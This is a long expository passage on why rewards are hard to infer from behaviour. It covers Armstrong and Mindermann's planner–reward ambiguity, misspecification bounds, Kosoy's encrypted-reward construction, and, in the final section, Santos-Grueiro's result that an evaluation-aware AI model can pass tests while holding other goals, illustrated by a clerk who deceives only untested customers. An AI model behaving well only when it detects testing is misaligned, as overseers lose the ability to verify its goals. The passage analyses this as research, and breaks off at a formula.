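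The size of c is a more serious concern. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit. Under this rule, an explanation ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely, so "within c of the minimum" is a strong statement only if c is a handful of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann give no figure for c, but nothing in their results suggests that the true explanation is shorter than its rivals. Reversing a sign takes a few bits, but either the true pair or its negation may need the extra instruction.

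Other critics want to exclude the absurd planners. One proposal counts running time as well as program length, since the greedy planner seems to need a fresh run of π for every action it considers. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that this changes little. The indifferent planner takes no longer than π itself, and a greedy planner that can read the program for Rπ can recognise its form and run π just once. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only that of the planner fails because the greedy planner is simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does exclude all three pairs, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in half of the states with the greedy pair in the rest can still meet this requirement.

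None of these proposals excludes the negation of the true pair, because −p is about as long, as fast and as sensitive to rewards as p. The learner could exclude it by assuming that people generally do what is good for them. This assumption is plausible, but it still allows the greedy pair, in which the man never makes a mistake.

The same ambiguity of sign occurs in current machine learning. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies learning from several experts who compare pairs of behaviours i and j. The probability that expert k prefers i is σ(αₖ(R(i) − R(j))), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and αₖ is the expert's reliability. A negative αₖ describes someone who tends to choose the worse option. These probabilities depend only on the product of reliability and reward difference, so reversing the signs of R and every αₖ leaves them unchanged.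 We can therefore learn from the comparisons that two groups of experts contradict each other, but not which group to believe.

Another objection is that human behaviour contains so much information that it must be enough to determine a person's preferences and biases. A reader raised this in response to *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, where Armstrong restates his argument by claiming that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else. Armstrong replied that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all human behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

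In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* he gives an example with numbers. Someone bids for chocolate in an auction designed so that it pays to bid one's true valuation. Before each sale the announcer mentions either 60 or 0. The person bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate the bids are €40 and €20. The announcer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". At least six explanations fit:

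| Biases | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Drawn towards numbers just heard | Milk chocolate |
| None | Milk chocolate, and the pleasure of naming a price near the last number heard |
| Drawn towards numbers, and swayed by pleasant words | Dark chocolate |
| Swayed by pleasant words | Dark chocolate, and the pleasure of naming a nearby price |
| Drawn towards numbers | Dark chocolate, and the pleasure of eating things with pleasant descriptions |
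| None | Dark chocolate, and both of these pleasures |

Choosing one of the six explanations requires log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain. Two of the explanations imply that the person prefers milk chocolate, and the other four imply a preference for dark.

An obvious next step is another experiment, such as letting the bidder choose the number that the announcer mentions. Someone who enjoys naming nearby prices would choose 0 to pay less, while someone who knows about the bias and wants to avoid it would choose their true valuation. But if the bidder chooses the true valuation, a learner can still defend full rationality by adding a pleasure in naming true valuations when asked. Armstrong replies that this looks contrived only to someone who already assumes that people want money and regard the announcer's number as irrelevant. Here he again relies on the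 unproved conjecture. Each added pleasure makes the explanation longer, but the greedy pair avoids this because Rπ accounts for the result of every possible experiment with a single addition of at most c to the length.

### Assuming a planner

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. A learner would need these same normative assumptions, and the practical question is how few are enough.

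An observer might also look at how the person reaches a decision. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has bet so confidently that he may have a stronger one. Alice stays in. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his manner that she will. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If the procedure in her head calculates odds from the cards and stays in when they are good, she wants the money. But to infer this, the observer needs another assumption, about which parts of the procedure represent the cards, the odds and Bob.

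In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong also suggests that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a pointer, such as an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, he said no, but he expected it to come much closer than other approaches.

A more direct approach writes known biases into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model people who have false beliefs or whose choices are inconsistent over time. The learner starts with probabilities for different preferences and biases, and updates both as it sees what the person chooses.

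The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first delay and more slowly afterwards. Suppose the man divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. Chocolate gives him a pleasure of 6 at once and a harm of 10 a day later. In the evening, when the bar is in front of him, eating it is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1, so he eats it. Asked the day before, he values eating the same bar at 6/2 − 10/3 ≈ −0.33, so he declines it. With ordinary discounting, an extra day's delay would multiply the pleasure and the harm by the same factor, and he would never change his mind. A learner that assumes ordinary discounting must therefore treat one of his choices as noise. A learner given his planner and the pleasure of 6 can infer from both choices that the harm is between 9 and 12.

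The learner still cannot tell from his choices whether it should hide the chocolate. It should if his impatience is a bias, because the harm then outweighs the pleasure, but not if the impatience is part of what he wants. Knowing the type of discounting does not remove the older ambiguity either. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate find that the rewards of such agents are only partially identifiable.

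A learner can try to learn the planner instead of relying on biases written by hand. In 2019, Shah and colleagues started from a noisily rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. They also trained the planner on examples with known rewards. The second method does not contradict the theorem, because the examples contain information beyond the agent's policy. But somebody has to supply the true rewards, and the learner has to assume that people make the same kinds of mistake in new tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann call this work a promising first try, while Skalse and Abate report that the experiments showed significant practical difficulties.

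Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI trained on human behaviour could mistake people's irrationalities for values and optimise for them. They add that an AI that identifies the irrationalities correctly can exploit them. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that even a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

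### How much a slightly wrong planner matters

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct planner leads to a nearly correct reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that in general it does not. The paper uses the distance between reward functions from the previous section, which reaches 1 when the two functions rank all policies in opposite orders.

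They first consider a learner whose model predicts a policy slightly different from the real one. If the model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, then even an arbitrarily small error in the policy guarantees no limit below 1 on the error in the reward function. The result applies to noisy rationality. Suppose the man chooses between chocolate and fruit with β = 1. If chocolate is worth 0.02 more to him, he takes it 50.5 percent of the time, and if fruit is worth 0.02 more, he takes chocolate 49.5 percent of the time. An error of one percentage point in the predicted frequency can therefore make the learner infer the opposite preference.

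The choice frequencies determine how much reward the agent loses with each such mistake only if β is known. A loss of 0.02 with β = 1 produces the same frequencies as a loss of 2 with β = 0.01, which would make the agent extremely erratic.

Errors in the discount factor are worse, because they can distort the inferred reward even when the person chooses some actions much more often than others. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be 0.5 or more. The only exceptions are environments in which actions don't affect what happens next. If we remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies and picture the two reward functions as arrows, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees between them.

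An example shows where the error comes from. A patient can accept an unpleasant treatment now and be healthy from the next step on, which is worth 1,000 more than staying ill. The patient's discount factor is 0.9, so the benefit is worth 900 today. The unpleasantness is worth −901, so accepting is worse than refusing by 1, and at β = 1 the patient refuses 73 percent of the time. A learner that is given the value of health but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 values the benefit at 890, and from the same 73 percent it infers that the unpleasantness is worth −891. As long as the learner keeps the wrong discount factor and stays in the same environment, the two errors cancel and it correctly recommends refusing. If someone later corrects the discount factor to 0.9 without estimating the rewards again, the learner calculates 900 − 891 = 9 and recommends the treatment. It now overvalues the treatment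 by 10, which is the 0.01 error in the discount factor times 1,000, so the error grows with the difference in value between the states.

The same lower bound of 0.5 applies when the learner is wrong about the transition probabilities. A wrong value of β does not change the ranking of policies as long as β is not negative, because it only rescales the rewards. A negative β would describe someone who tends to choose the worse option, and the learner would again face the double negation.

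These are all worst cases over every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions in advance might exclude the bad cases, provided the true one remains in the set. They also recommend combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence and examining a learned reward function before relying on it. Errors may be smaller in practice than in these worst cases. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021 confirmed that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors became smaller as the models improved.

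### Beliefs, and demonstrators who are not optimal

A person's beliefs about the environment are also part of the planner. Rawat and Rust (August 2026) treat beliefs and rewards as unknowns in the same problem. In the earlier example with 100 states and 4 actions, a person's beliefs about where each action leads add 39,600 unknowns to the 400 rewards, while the policy still provides only 300 numbers.

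Economists therefore fix either the rewards or the beliefs to estimate the other. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that could reasonably treat the reward as known: 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. After also restricting the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could estimate what players believed about the effect of each serve direction from where they served at each score. More often, economists assume that people's beliefs are correct and estimate the rewards. If the beliefs are wrong, the estimated rewards will contain the error. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. A driver who avoids a tunnel because she wrongly thinks it is closed will appear to dislike tunnels, and a navigation system that learned from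 her would keep sending her the long way round.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that anyone in the data behaves optimally. It uses several imperfect demonstrators and assumes no formula for their mistakes, but each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on how much value they lose compared with the best policy. The learner discards every reward function under which some demonstrator would exceed their limit, so each new demonstrator can only shrink the remaining set. The paper gives conditions under which the optimal policy does nearly as well as possible under every reward function in that set. One of these conditions requires the demonstrators' behaviour to cover enough of the possibilities, but does not require any of them to be close to optimal. The paper also constructs data on which methods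 based on noisy rationality or on rankings keep a fixed error, while the error of its own method can be made arbitrarily small.

The learner uses the declared limits in place of the missing planner. Suppose the rewards for chocolate and fruit add up to 1, and the true values are 0.35 and 0.65. The man always eats chocolate, so he loses 0.3. If someone declares he loses at most 0.1, the learner discards the true reward function. A limit of 0.3 keeps it, along with every reward function under which chocolate is better. A limit of 1 discards nothing. The theorems of Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits never exclude the true reward function, but the man's behaviour cannot show which limit is right.

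Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's average regret shrinks towards zero, which doesn't require declaring a limit for each person. This assumption fits their example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering a taste for thrillers, but it excludes the man who wants to stop eating chocolate and gives in every night, because his average regret never shrinks. A learner that made this assumption about him would conclude after enough evenings that he wants chocolate.

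## A reward hidden by cryptography: Kosoy's construction

In the environment of Kosoy's *IRL is hard*, unlike in the previous two cases, the demonstrator's behaviour contains enough information to determine the reward function. But secure encryption prevents any learner that only watches the demonstrator from extracting this information in a feasible time. The learner knows how the demonstrator plans and knows the whole reward function except for one bit, α, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

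Suppose a woman eats at the same restaurant every evening and prefers either soup or fish. Before each meal the cook, who knows her taste, tosses a coin. On heads, the menu offers both dishes and she orders the one she prefers. On tails, it offers only the other dish, so she eats that. An observer who sees only what she eats will see soup on about half the evenings, whichever dish she prefers. If the observer could also read the menu, they would know her taste after one meal.

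In Kosoy's environment, the menu is in full view but encrypted. A watcher with unlimited computing power could read it, so the obstacle is purely computational. The obstacles in the previous sections were informational, as if the cook had hidden the menu, and no amount of computation would overcome them.

### Trapdoor permutations and inner products

A trapdoor permutation maps each n-bit string to an n-bit string, and never maps two strings to the same one. Anyone with the public key b can compute the encryption e(x, b) of a message x. The owner of the matching private key v can recover x, because d(e(x, b), v) = x. Recovering x without v is infeasible. A computation is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 256, n³ is about 17 million, while the number of possible messages has 78 digits.

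The best-known candidate is RSA. In a toy version, the public rule is to raise a number to the third power and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. This turns 5 into 26, because 125 = 3 × 33 + 26. The private rule uses the seventh power and turns 26 back into 5. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private rule, so real keys use numbers far harder to factor.

The construction also uses the inner product t·x of two bit strings, which is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, 1011·1100 = 1 and 1011·0100 = 0. In 1989 Goldreich and Levin proved that if someone who sees only the encryption of x and a random string t could guess t·x noticeably more than half of the time, they could also recover x. Encryption that hides x therefore hides t·x too.

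### An episode, step by step

The demonstrator plays many episodes against an environment with two parts. The Gamemaster runs the game and knows α. The Adversary tries to minimise the demonstrator's reward. Both are programs. Unlike the environments in earlier sections, this one responds differently depending on what the demonstrator wants. Each episode has six steps:

1. The Gamemaster generates two pairs of keys, (b₁, v₁) and (b₂, v₂), and publishes the public keys b₁ and b₂.
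2. The Adversary privately sends the Gamemaster a string s of 2n bits, a bit g and an index h, which is 1 or 2.
3. The demonstrator picks two random messages, x₁ and x₂, and publishes their encryptions, y₁ and y₂.
4. The Gamemaster decrypts both and tosses a hidden coin β. It then publishes two test strings, t₁ and t₂, which are random except for one condition. If β = 0, both test bits, t₁·x₁ and t₂·x₂, must equal 1 − α. If β = 1, one test bit must be 0 and the other 1.
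5. The demonstrator, who knows both messages, computes both test bits and opens one message by publishing it as x together with its index i. If one test bit equals α, the demonstrator opens that message. If neither does, the demonstrator picks one at random.
6. The Gamemaster publishes s, g and h.

The learner sees everything except the private keys, the coin and the unopened message. Steps 3 and 5 describe the demonstrator's best strategy, but the rules allow other choices. Step 4 in the post twice has t₁ where the second string should be t₂, and the coin is once labeled c in the post's analysis.

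Suppose α = 1, x₁ = 1011 and x₂ = 0110. If β = 1, the Gamemaster might publish t₁ = 1100 and t₂ = 1001, which give test bits of 1 and 0. The demonstrator opens the first message, and the learner can check that its test bit is 1. If β = 0, the Gamemaster might publish t₁ = 0100 and t₂ = 1001, which both give test bits of 0, so the demonstrator has to open a message whose test bit is 0.

The demonstrator's reward for the episode is r₁ + r₂ + r₃, where

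r₁ = [e(x, bᵢ) = yᵢ] · (1 + [tᵢ·x = α]),

r₂ = −[s·y₁y₂ = g],

r₃ = −(1 − [tᵢ·x = α]) · [i = h].

A square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and y₁y₂ is the two encryptions written one after the other. The term r₁ gives a reward of 1 for opening a message honestly and another 1 if its test bit equals α. The other two terms are penalties that depend on the Adversary's guesses.

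### What a watcher can compute

There are four possible combinations of α and β:

| α | β | Test bit of the opened message | Test bit of the unopened message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner can compute only the third column, where 0 and 1 are equally likely for either value of α. The fourth column is always the opposite of α. A learner with unlimited computing power could encrypt every possible message until one matched the unopened encryption, compute its test bit and know α after one episode.

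A feasible learner can't do this. If a fast learner could guess α noticeably better than chance from one episode, a code-breaker could use it to attack the encryption. She starts with a public key, an encryption y of an unknown message x, and a random string t, and wants to guess t·x. She generates a second pair of keys, a second message and a second random test string, then shows the learner an episode in which the demonstrator has opened her message and left y unopened. This looks exactly like a real episode in which α is the opposite of t·x, so she guesses the opposite of the learner's answer and is right as often as the learner is. By the Goldreich-Levin theorem, she could then recover x, so the encryption would not be secure.

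Watching more episodes does not change this, because each episode uses new keys. A feasible learner's advantage from q episodes is at most about q times the advantage it can gain from one. With secure encryption, the single-episode advantage shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, so the total stays negligible as long as q is at most some fixed power of n.

### What not knowing α costs

After watching, the learner has to take over the demonstrator's role. It can encrypt messages and open one honestly without knowing α, so it gets part of the reward. If it guesses α at random, its expected rewards compare with the demonstrator's as follows:

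| | Demonstrator, β = 0 | Demonstrator, β = 1 | Guessing learner, β = 0 | Guessing learner, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| r₂ | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| r₃ | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Total | 0 | 3/2 | 0 | 3/4 |

Averaged over the coin, the demonstrator's expected reward is 3/2 − 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4 per episode, and the learner's is 3/8. The learner earns as much as the demonstrator if it guesses correctly and 0 on average if it guesses wrongly.

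The figure of 3/8 applies only to the first episode the learner plays. A learner that has encrypted its own messages knows them both and can compute both test bits. If these agree, then β = 0 and α must be the opposite of their common value. On average, the learner would learn α this way in its second episode. A change that Kosoy introduces for the case in which control passes back and forth prevents this by having the Gamemaster always set β = 1 when the learner is acting. The test bits then always differ and reveal nothing about α, so the learner keeps earning 3/4 per episode, whereas knowing α would earn it 3/2.

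### What the Adversary is for

Kosoy advises readers to ignore the Adversary at first and consider only r₁. The cryptographic argument works without the two penalties as long as the demonstrator plays the strategy above. But under r₁ alone, the demonstrator could vary some of its choices without lowering its reward, and those choices could carry a signal.

For example, the demonstrator could keep picking new messages until the first bit of y₁ equalled α. The learner would then read α from y₁. The term r₂ penalizes this. The Adversary either has access to the demonstrator's program or learns from earlier episodes, so it would notice the pattern, choose s to pick out the first bit of y₁, and set g to the value it expects. The demonstrator would lose 1 in every episode instead of 1/2 on average, and the expected total would fall from 3/4 to 1/4. Any pattern in y₁ and y₂ that the Adversary can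 detect lowers the expected total in a similar way, so the demonstrator does best to make them look completely random.

The post needs to exclude the all-zero string s but does not. The inner product of such a string with anything is 0, so the Adversary could set g = 0 and impose the full penalty every time, whatever the demonstrator did. The demonstrator would then have no reason to avoid patterns.

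The term r₃ does the same for the choice of which message to open when β = 0. Suppose the demonstrator always opened the first message in these episodes if α = 0 and the second if α = 1. The learner would then see one index in three quarters of all episodes and could infer α. The Adversary would set h to that index, reducing the demonstrator's expected total from 3/4 to 1/2.

Together, the penalties make the best feasible strategy essentially unique, meaning that no feasible computation can distinguish any other optimal strategy from it. A demonstrator who cares enough about the future may still accept a temporary loss to signal information to the learner, despite the penalties.

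### How secure the encryption has to be

Nobody has proved that trapdoor permutations exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but infeasible to find. The evidence for secure encryption is that people have attacked it for decades without success, and AI systems now attack it too. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found two ways to reduce the cost of attacking 1,024-bit RSA keys, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

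Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours of an AI having broken RSA altogether were false. The rumours came from the discovery of an attack on newer, lattice-based encryption standards that would require a future quantum computer and more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A panel of cryptographers found that the discovery gave conventional computers no new way to break lattice-based encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026 US agencies warned that discoveries by AI companies affected the security of some systems in use, but saw no immediate and widespread threat.

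These attacks matter less to Kosoy's result than to banks, which depend on the particular keys they use. The construction needs only one secure scheme, with keys as long as necessary. Faster attacks on keys of one length don't affect it, but a feasible way to break keys of every length would defeat the version built on that scheme. A large quantum computer would provide such a method for RSA. Lattice-based schemes might replace RSA, since Kosoy expects that the construction does not need the encryption to be a permutation.

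Even if all public-key cryptography failed, there might still be one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse but have no private key. In that case, Kosoy notes, the impossibility result would still hold, but the environment would require a lot of computation because the Gamemaster would have to recover the demonstrator's messages without a key. Kosoy also considers it unlikely that anyone could turn a failure of encryption into a feasible learning algorithm that does well in every feasible environment.

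### The dispute over hostile environments

The first commenter under the post found it unsurprising that an adversarial environment can do harm, and pointed out that the learner could simply ask. The demonstrator would use the index i in one episode to announce α. It would lose about 3/8 once, and the learner would know α from then on. The commenter concluded that the counterexample works only if the environment penalises every deviation from ideal behaviour and prevents communication.

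Kosoy answered that hostility alone does not generally prevent learning. Some algorithms for choosing among slot machines do almost as well in the long run as always playing the best single machine, even when an opponent sets the payouts, because they choose partly at random and the opponent can't predict their choices. Kosoy's answer about asking was that people cannot state their preferences formally, and that inferring a reward from behaviour was meant to avoid having to do so. This second answer describes human values fairly, but it does not apply to the construction, where the demonstrator knows α and could announce it with a single digit.

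Another commenter agreed that learning algorithms need guarantees in realistic environments, but did not accept that this environment exposed a flaw in IRL. The commenter argued that, in practice, computational hardness is an obstacle only when someone has deliberately created it, as in cryptography. Satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, is hard in the worst case, yet SAT solvers are useful. Finding the shortest round trip through many cities is also hard, but people need only a reasonably short one.

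Kosoy replied that computational hardness stops people all the time. A machine that could solve any SAT problem quickly would almost fully automate engineering design and mathematical proof, and existing solvers are nowhere near that. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a later algorithm from OpenAI that solves SAT with conditions of bounded length faster than most theorists had thought possible, but its running time is still far from any fixed power of the number of variables. Finding an encrypted message can also be written as a SAT problem, but this adds variables for the encryption steps. With enough extra variables, the new algorithm can be slower than trying every message.

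Kosoy also argued that approximate answers might not be good enough, because if human values are fragile, a small error in a learned reward function could be catastrophic. She added that even a good approximation is probably infeasible for many problems, citing the Unique Games Conjecture, which was unproved at the time. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture as saying that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation is enough. OpenAI released a proof with a computer-checked version in October 2026, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*.

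The proof strengthens this part of Kosoy's reply because she can now cite a theorem instead of a conjecture. One example is the problem of dividing people into two groups so that as many pairs of friends as possible are separated. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 percent of the maximum possible number of pairs. The proof implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

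The new theorem does not strengthen the impossibility result, which depends on trapdoor permutations and not on the Unique Games Conjecture. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem, whereas encryption needs randomly generated instances that are hard to solve without a key and easy with one. The theorem also does not show that inferring a person's reward from everyday behaviour is one of the hard problems.

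Kosoy argued that hard cases are not unusual, citing Impagliazzo and Levin's proof that if cryptography is possible, some of the hardest problems in NP remain hard on average for instances drawn almost uniformly at random. She challenged her critics to define a natural class of environments that excludes her example but still includes other agents about as complex as the learner. She argued that in AI safety, anyone who calls the bad environment exceptional has to prove it. The commenter replied that many theorems of this kind exist, and that in practice they all need an environment that behaves like a smarter agent hostile to the learner.

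The restaurant example shows how hostile the environment must be for the result to hold. The woman's meals reveal nothing about her taste only because the cook knows it and balances the evenings exactly. If a cook who did not know her taste offered a single random dish on tails, she would eat her preferred dish on 75 percent of evenings, and a watcher would soon notice. Even if the informed cook offered only the disliked dish on 49 percent of evenings instead of 50, she would eat her preferred dish about 5,100 times in 10,000. Chance typically moves that number by only about 50, so a patient watcher could infer her taste without reading the menus. Hiding α completely therefore requires an environment designed around α to conceal it, and few people live in such an environment.

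Kosoy's wider claim is more modest and harder to dismiss. She calls the example maximally bad but not exceptional, and expects that in a typical complex environment a learner could extract some, but not all, of the important information about the reward. This is an intuition, not a theorem, but it is somewhat plausible because encryption can conceal information about a reward even when nobody is trying to hide it from the learner. For example, an office worker may choose between offers that arrive in encrypted messages. A learner that watches only network traffic sees which offers the worker accepts but not which ones she rejects. The worker encrypts her messages to protect them from thieves, but this also stops the learner from reading them. Unlike the learner in the construction, this one could ask her for access, and nobody would punish her for granting it.

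### Other worst-case limits

Other theorems limit how efficiently a learner can infer a reward when it has too little data or practice. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as n log n, where n here is the number of states. Going from 100 states to 1,000 therefore multiplies the minimum by about 15. Metelli and colleagues prove that the data needed to estimate the whole feasible set grows at least with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as much data. More data would overcome both limits, but unlimited computing power would not. In Kosoy's environment, the obstacle is a lack of computing power, and more data would not help.

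Zhao, Wang and Bai's *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* gives efficient methods for problems with finitely many states. This does not contradict Kosoy, because "efficient" here means that running time grows slowly with the number of states, and her environment has a different state for every combination of keys and messages. With 256-bit messages there are more than 2²⁵⁶ states, and an algorithm that has to visit each one is no faster than trying every message.

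A result closer to Kosoy's comes from robotics. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that without further assumptions, no efficient IRL algorithm can learn a competitive policy in the worst case. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty for a learner that cannot do everything the expert does. For instance, a humanoid robot may be able to complete a backflip from the halfway point but unable to reach that point.

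They use a lower bound that Jia and colleagues proved in 2024 for tasks of H steps with two actions at each step. In some environments, and for some sets of up to 2ᴴ policies that don't include the expert's, the number of queries needed to find a policy within 1/4 of the best is roughly proportional to the number of policies in the set. With 30 steps, the set can contain about a billion policies. The bound holds whether the learner queries the environment or asks the expert how good an action is.

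Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call this a limit on computational efficiency, but they count interactions with the environment. A learner that already knew how the environment worked would not need those interactions. They give such a learner a method that needs few demonstrations, since the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, but the method compares every pair of policies. For a million policies, the logarithm is about 14 and the number of pairs is about 500 billion. As in Kosoy's construction, a modest record contains the information the learner needs, and the difficulty lies in processing it. But 500 billion comparisons are feasible with enough computing power, and a smaller set of policies requires fewer.

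Their way around the limit is a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. It requires the learner's policies to offer nearly as much improvement as an unrestricted choice of actions would, in the states the expert visits and under every reward function in the permitted class. The learner does not have to copy the expert's actions. Under this condition, the loss from the learner's limited abilities grows only in proportion to the length of the task, and the learner can avoid an exponential search by practising from states in the expert's demonstrations.

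A richer set of policies would not help Kosoy's learner, because it can already carry out the demonstrator's strategy for either value of α. Practice under the original rules would help, since one episode with β = 0 reveals α. Practice would not help if the Gamemaster always set β = 1 for the learner, but the Gamemaster can follow that rule only if it can tell the learner from the demonstrator.

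## An agent that can tell when it is being tested

The earlier results assume that watching a demonstrator does not change what it does. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops this assumption. Here the demonstrator is an AI model, and the learner is whoever tests it. Santos-Grueiro asks whether good behaviour in tests shows that the model has the goals its developers intended.

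### The theorem and its assumptions

In Santos-Grueiro's framework, a test is a finite procedure that puts the agent in a limited set of situations and records only what it does. A situation is a history h, which contains everything the tester and the agent have done so far. The agent may also receive a signal z, which can be anything that tends to differ between tests and ordinary use, such as the format of a question. Its policy has the form

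π_θ(a | h, z),

the probability of action a given the history and the signal. Here θ is a hypothesis about the agent, for example that it has a certain reward function. An agent is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a signal that carries any information about whether a test is under way. It need not understand what a test is. The definition covers an agent that hides its aims, but also one that has merely learned to be careful with questions in a certain format, because the two can look the same in a test.

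Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under a test if they give every possible record of the test the same probability. A hypothesis is verifiable if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

The theorem assumes that the test covers only some of the possible histories, that policies can depend on the signal, and that two hypotheses agree on every tested history but differ elsewhere. It concludes that the test cannot distinguish them. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a record as a product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the agent's moves, averaged over the signal. The agent's moves have the same probabilities under both hypotheses by assumption. The tester's moves do too, so each record is equally likely under both.

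Almost all of this follows from the definitions, since the theorem assumes the agreement that makes the hypotheses indistinguishable. The same proof works without the signal, for two agents that ignore z and differ only in situations the test left out. Similarly, in the work of Skalse and Abate, the rewards for transitions that never happen could take any value. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a more general result by Agarwal, who showed that finite observations cannot generally certify how a system behaves over an unlimited range of inputs.

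If behaviour depends only on the history, a tester who worries about some situation can add it to the test. But when behaviour also depends on the signal, the agent can answer a tester differently from a user who asks exactly the same thing, and adding more tests does not help as long as they all carry the signal.

A tester who somehow learned the agent's whole policy, both with and without the signal, would still face the theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann.

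### Two clerks with opposite rewards

Suppose a shop tests each new clerk by sending a tester who poses as a customer. A clerk who gives the tester too little change loses the job and earns nothing more. A clerk who passes goes on to serve 1,000 customers without any checks. The honest clerk's reward is 1 for each person who gets the right change and −1 for each person who gets too little. The dishonest clerk's reward is the exact opposite. If both recognise the tester, their total rewards are:

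| Clerk | Right change in the test | Too little change in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 | −1 |
| Dishonest | −1 + 1,000 = 999 | 1 |

Both clerks do best by passing the test. A learner that assumes they would act the same way when unobserved infers the honest reward function for both, and for the dishonest clerk that inference is as wrong as it could be.

Now suppose that testers and ordinary customers come mixed together during a trial week, and that the dishonest clerk's guess about who is a tester is right 90 percent of the time. He gives the right change to anyone he takes for a tester and too little to everyone else, so he fails one test in ten. If the shop starts out thinking that either type of clerk is equally likely, its opinion changes as follows:

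| Tests passed in a row | Chance that a dishonest clerk passes them all | Chance that this clerk is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 47% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% |
| 44 | 1% | 1% |

If honest clerks never made mistakes, a single failure would prove dishonesty. But if both clerks miscount one time in twenty when they try to give the right change, the shop needs about 100 tests instead of 44 to be equally sure that an honest clerk is honest.

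These numbers depend on the clerk's errors being independent. If all the testers wear the same shoes, and he recognises testers by their shoes, he will recognise either all of them or none. If there is a 90 percent chance that he knows about the shoes, the chance that he is dishonest stays at 47 percent however many tests he passes.

They also depend on him acting on his guesses. If half the people he serves in the trial week are testers, someone he takes for an ordinary customer is a tester 10 percent of the time. Shortchanging that person gains him 2 but carries a 10 percent risk of losing almost 1,000. A far-sighted clerk would therefore give everyone the right change until the trial week ended, and the shop would learn no more than if he recognised every tester. If the tests never ended and he valued his wages enough, he would give the right change indefinitely. That would protect the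 customers, but the shop would never find out what he wanted.

Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in ordinary use:

V ≤ √(2·I(Z; R)).

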